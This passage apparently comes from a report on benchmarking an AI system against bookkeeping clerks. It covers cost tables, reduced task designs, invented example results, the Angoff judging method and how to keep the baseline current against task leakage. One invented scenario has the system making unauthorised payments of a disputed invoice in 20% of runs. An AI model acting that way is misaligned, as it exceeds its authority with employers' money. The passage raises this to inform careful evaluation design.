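| Total | | $477,396 |

The table leaves out payments to clerks who drop out, the cost of running the AI system and any fee employers ask for. A budget of half a million dollars would be tight.

### If each clerk does only some of the tasks

The obvious way to reduce the hours needed is to give each clerk fewer tasks. The system still does all 16. The evaluator assigns the tasks so that, for any two of them, some clerks do both, then adjusts for differences in how hard the clerks' sets were. The language-teaching study, which also needs about 2,400 hours of professionals' time, has a similar reduced design as a fallback if too few people take part.

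The next table uses median wages and again assumes that lasting differences account for 20% of the variance on one task. The last column gives the share of clerks that a system would outscore if its real level matched the 90th-percentile clerk's.

| Tasks per clerk | Testing and grading | Reliability of clerks' scores | Clerks outscored by a system truly at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
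| 16 | $213,480 | 0.80 | 87% |
| 8 | $106,740 | 0.67 | 85% |
| 4 | $53,370 | 0.50 | 82% |

Halving the number of tasks saves about $107,000 but makes the clerks' scores noisier. Some average clerks get lucky on a short test and score very high, so a strong system appears to rank lower than it should. A statistical model can correct for this, but the percentile then depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the count of clerks who scored below the system. It also becomes much harder to compare each clerk with the system only on the tasks she does at work, because her test may include only two or three of them.

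A better use of the same idea is to keep 16 tasks per clerk but draw them from a set of 32. Testing and grading the clerks costs the same. The evaluator has to write more tasks, but the system is tested on twice as many, so its rank depends less on which ones the evaluator picked. Under the same assumptions, the number of clerks it has to outscore to support the general claim falls from about 147 to about 145. If the system's scores in the pilot vary more between tasks than people's do, the larger set is even more useful.

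### Three possible results

In the first invented result, the system outscores 149 of the 150 clerks and makes no unauthorised payments in 59 runs. The interval that accounts for uncertainty from the choice of clerks and tasks runs from the 93rd percentile to above the 99th. These results justify the claim: "In March 2027, version V performed above the 90th percentile of clerks employed by US organisations on computer-based bookkeeping tasks, when the clerks worked without AI and had two hours per task."

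In the second case, the system outscores 138 clerks, or 92%. The interval runs from the 87th percentile to the 95th, so the company can't announce that the system beat the 90th. It reports instead, "Version V outscored 138 of 150 clerks on 16 bookkeeping tasks, which is too close to the 90th percentile to show whether the system is above or below it." The company can't keep testing more clerks until the result improves unless the plan included that option and adjusted the thresholds for it.

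In the third, the system outscores 148 of the 150 clerks but pays the disputed invoice in 12 of its 59 runs, while 6 of the clerks pay it. The sentence is: "Version V had a higher average score than 148 of 150 clerks, but it made an unauthorised payment in 20% of runs, compared with 4% of clerks, so the study does not support the claim that it performs at the 90th percentile." The company may not quote the first half without the second.

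### When 150 clerks are too expensive

An evaluator with $50,000 should drop the percentile and test for competence. The Angoff method suits this because it needs judges, not a large sample of workers. The evaluator recruits about ten people who have supervised bookkeepers. These judges first agree on a description of a bookkeeper who is only just good enough to keep in the job. Each judge then does the tasks and estimates the chance that this borderline bookkeeper would succeed at each one. The judges compare their estimates, discuss the largest differences and estimate again.

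If the average estimates for the 16 tasks add up to a pass mark of 11.2, the borderline clerk should get about 11 tasks right. The spread of the ten judges' individual totals shows how far they agree. If the totals have a standard deviation of 1.6, the standard error of the pass mark is 1.6/√10, or about 0.5, and the 95% margin is about 1.1 tasks either way. A system that gets 13 tasks right has clearly passed, while one that gets 12 is within the margin. The rule about unauthorised payments applies separately.

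At 48 hours per judge and $52.80 an hour, the judges cost about $25,000, and grading ten runs of the system adds about $8,000. These figures exclude the cost of writing the tasks, so the evaluator would probably write only the 16 she needs. The result could support a claim such as "Version V met the standard that ten supervisors set for a minimally competent clerk on 16 tasks", but not one about the median clerk, let alone the 90th percentile.

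The method's weakness is that the judges have to imagine the borderline clerk. Experienced supervisors can forget how hard a task is for other people and set the standard too high. Giving the tasks to 15 working clerks would add about $24,000 to the cost and catch the worst mistakes. If 12 of the 15 fail, either the judges have described someone much better than a borderline clerk or many working clerks are below standard. The judges should look at the results before they settle the pass mark.

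### Keeping the baseline current

Tasks can leak if a clerk describes one online, or if a company whose system takes the test keeps the files and later trains on them. The evaluator can publish the marking method and a few sample tasks, keep the rest secret, and require AI companies to agree not to store or train on the test files.

Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* suggests how much new tasks can change a score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on GDPval's public tasks but 75.8% on Mercor's extended version, which adds newly written ones. Training on the public tasks could explain the difference, but the new tasks may also be harder. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic questions, Claude Opus 5 scored higher on the extended version (61.0%) than on the original (52.0%).

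Replacing tasks therefore requires new human scores. Each year, the evaluator could swap four of the 16 tasks for reserve versions and have 50 clerks do those four and four of the old ones. Scores on the old tasks show whether this year's clerks are stronger than the original sample, which lets the evaluator put the new tasks on the same scale. At median wages, this costs about $36,000 a year. An AI system can't take the clerks' place, because it may have seen the old tasks. Software like FinBalance's, which generates new sets of documents from human-written rules, can make the replacements cheaper. But Peh and colleagues warn that changes that don't affect how hard a task is for people can make it easier or harder for AI, so the evaluator also has to test the AI system on every new version.

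The job is changing too. O\*NET OnLine lists 1,613,400 employees for 2024, about 81,000 more than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for 2025, though some of the difference may come from revised estimates. The bureau projects a further 6% decline by 2035 and expects clerks to spend less time entering data and more time analysing clients' books. As that happens, a test from 2026 would give data entry too much weight. The evaluator should repeat the job analysis every two or three years and replace whole categories of tasks if necessary.

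A shrinking occupation can also change a system's percentile even if the system stays the same. If the weakest fifth of clerks lost their jobs and nobody replaced them, a system at the 90th percentile would fall to the 87.5th, because it would outrank 70 of every 80 remaining clerks.

The remaining clerks may also get better by using AI. Murray (2025) reports research from Stanford and MIT that found accountants who use generative AI support more clients and close the books faster. If AI tools raised every clerk's score by one standard deviation, a system at the 90th percentile of unaided clerks would be at about the 61st percentile of clerks with those tools. An evaluator could measure this effect by adding 50 clerks who use whatever AI their employers provide and repeating that part of the study each year. Fifty people are enough for a rough comparison, and the evaluator doesn't have to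 retest the original 150 to keep the unaided baseline.

AI systems change faster than the job or the people doing it. The best score on APEX-Accounting rose from 56.4% in July 2026 to 71.5% in November, although by then Mercor listed 100 tasks instead of 160. Each new version of a system needs its own test, but the clerks' scores can be reused until the tasks or the occupation changes, so each test costs only the system's runs and about $8,000 for grading.
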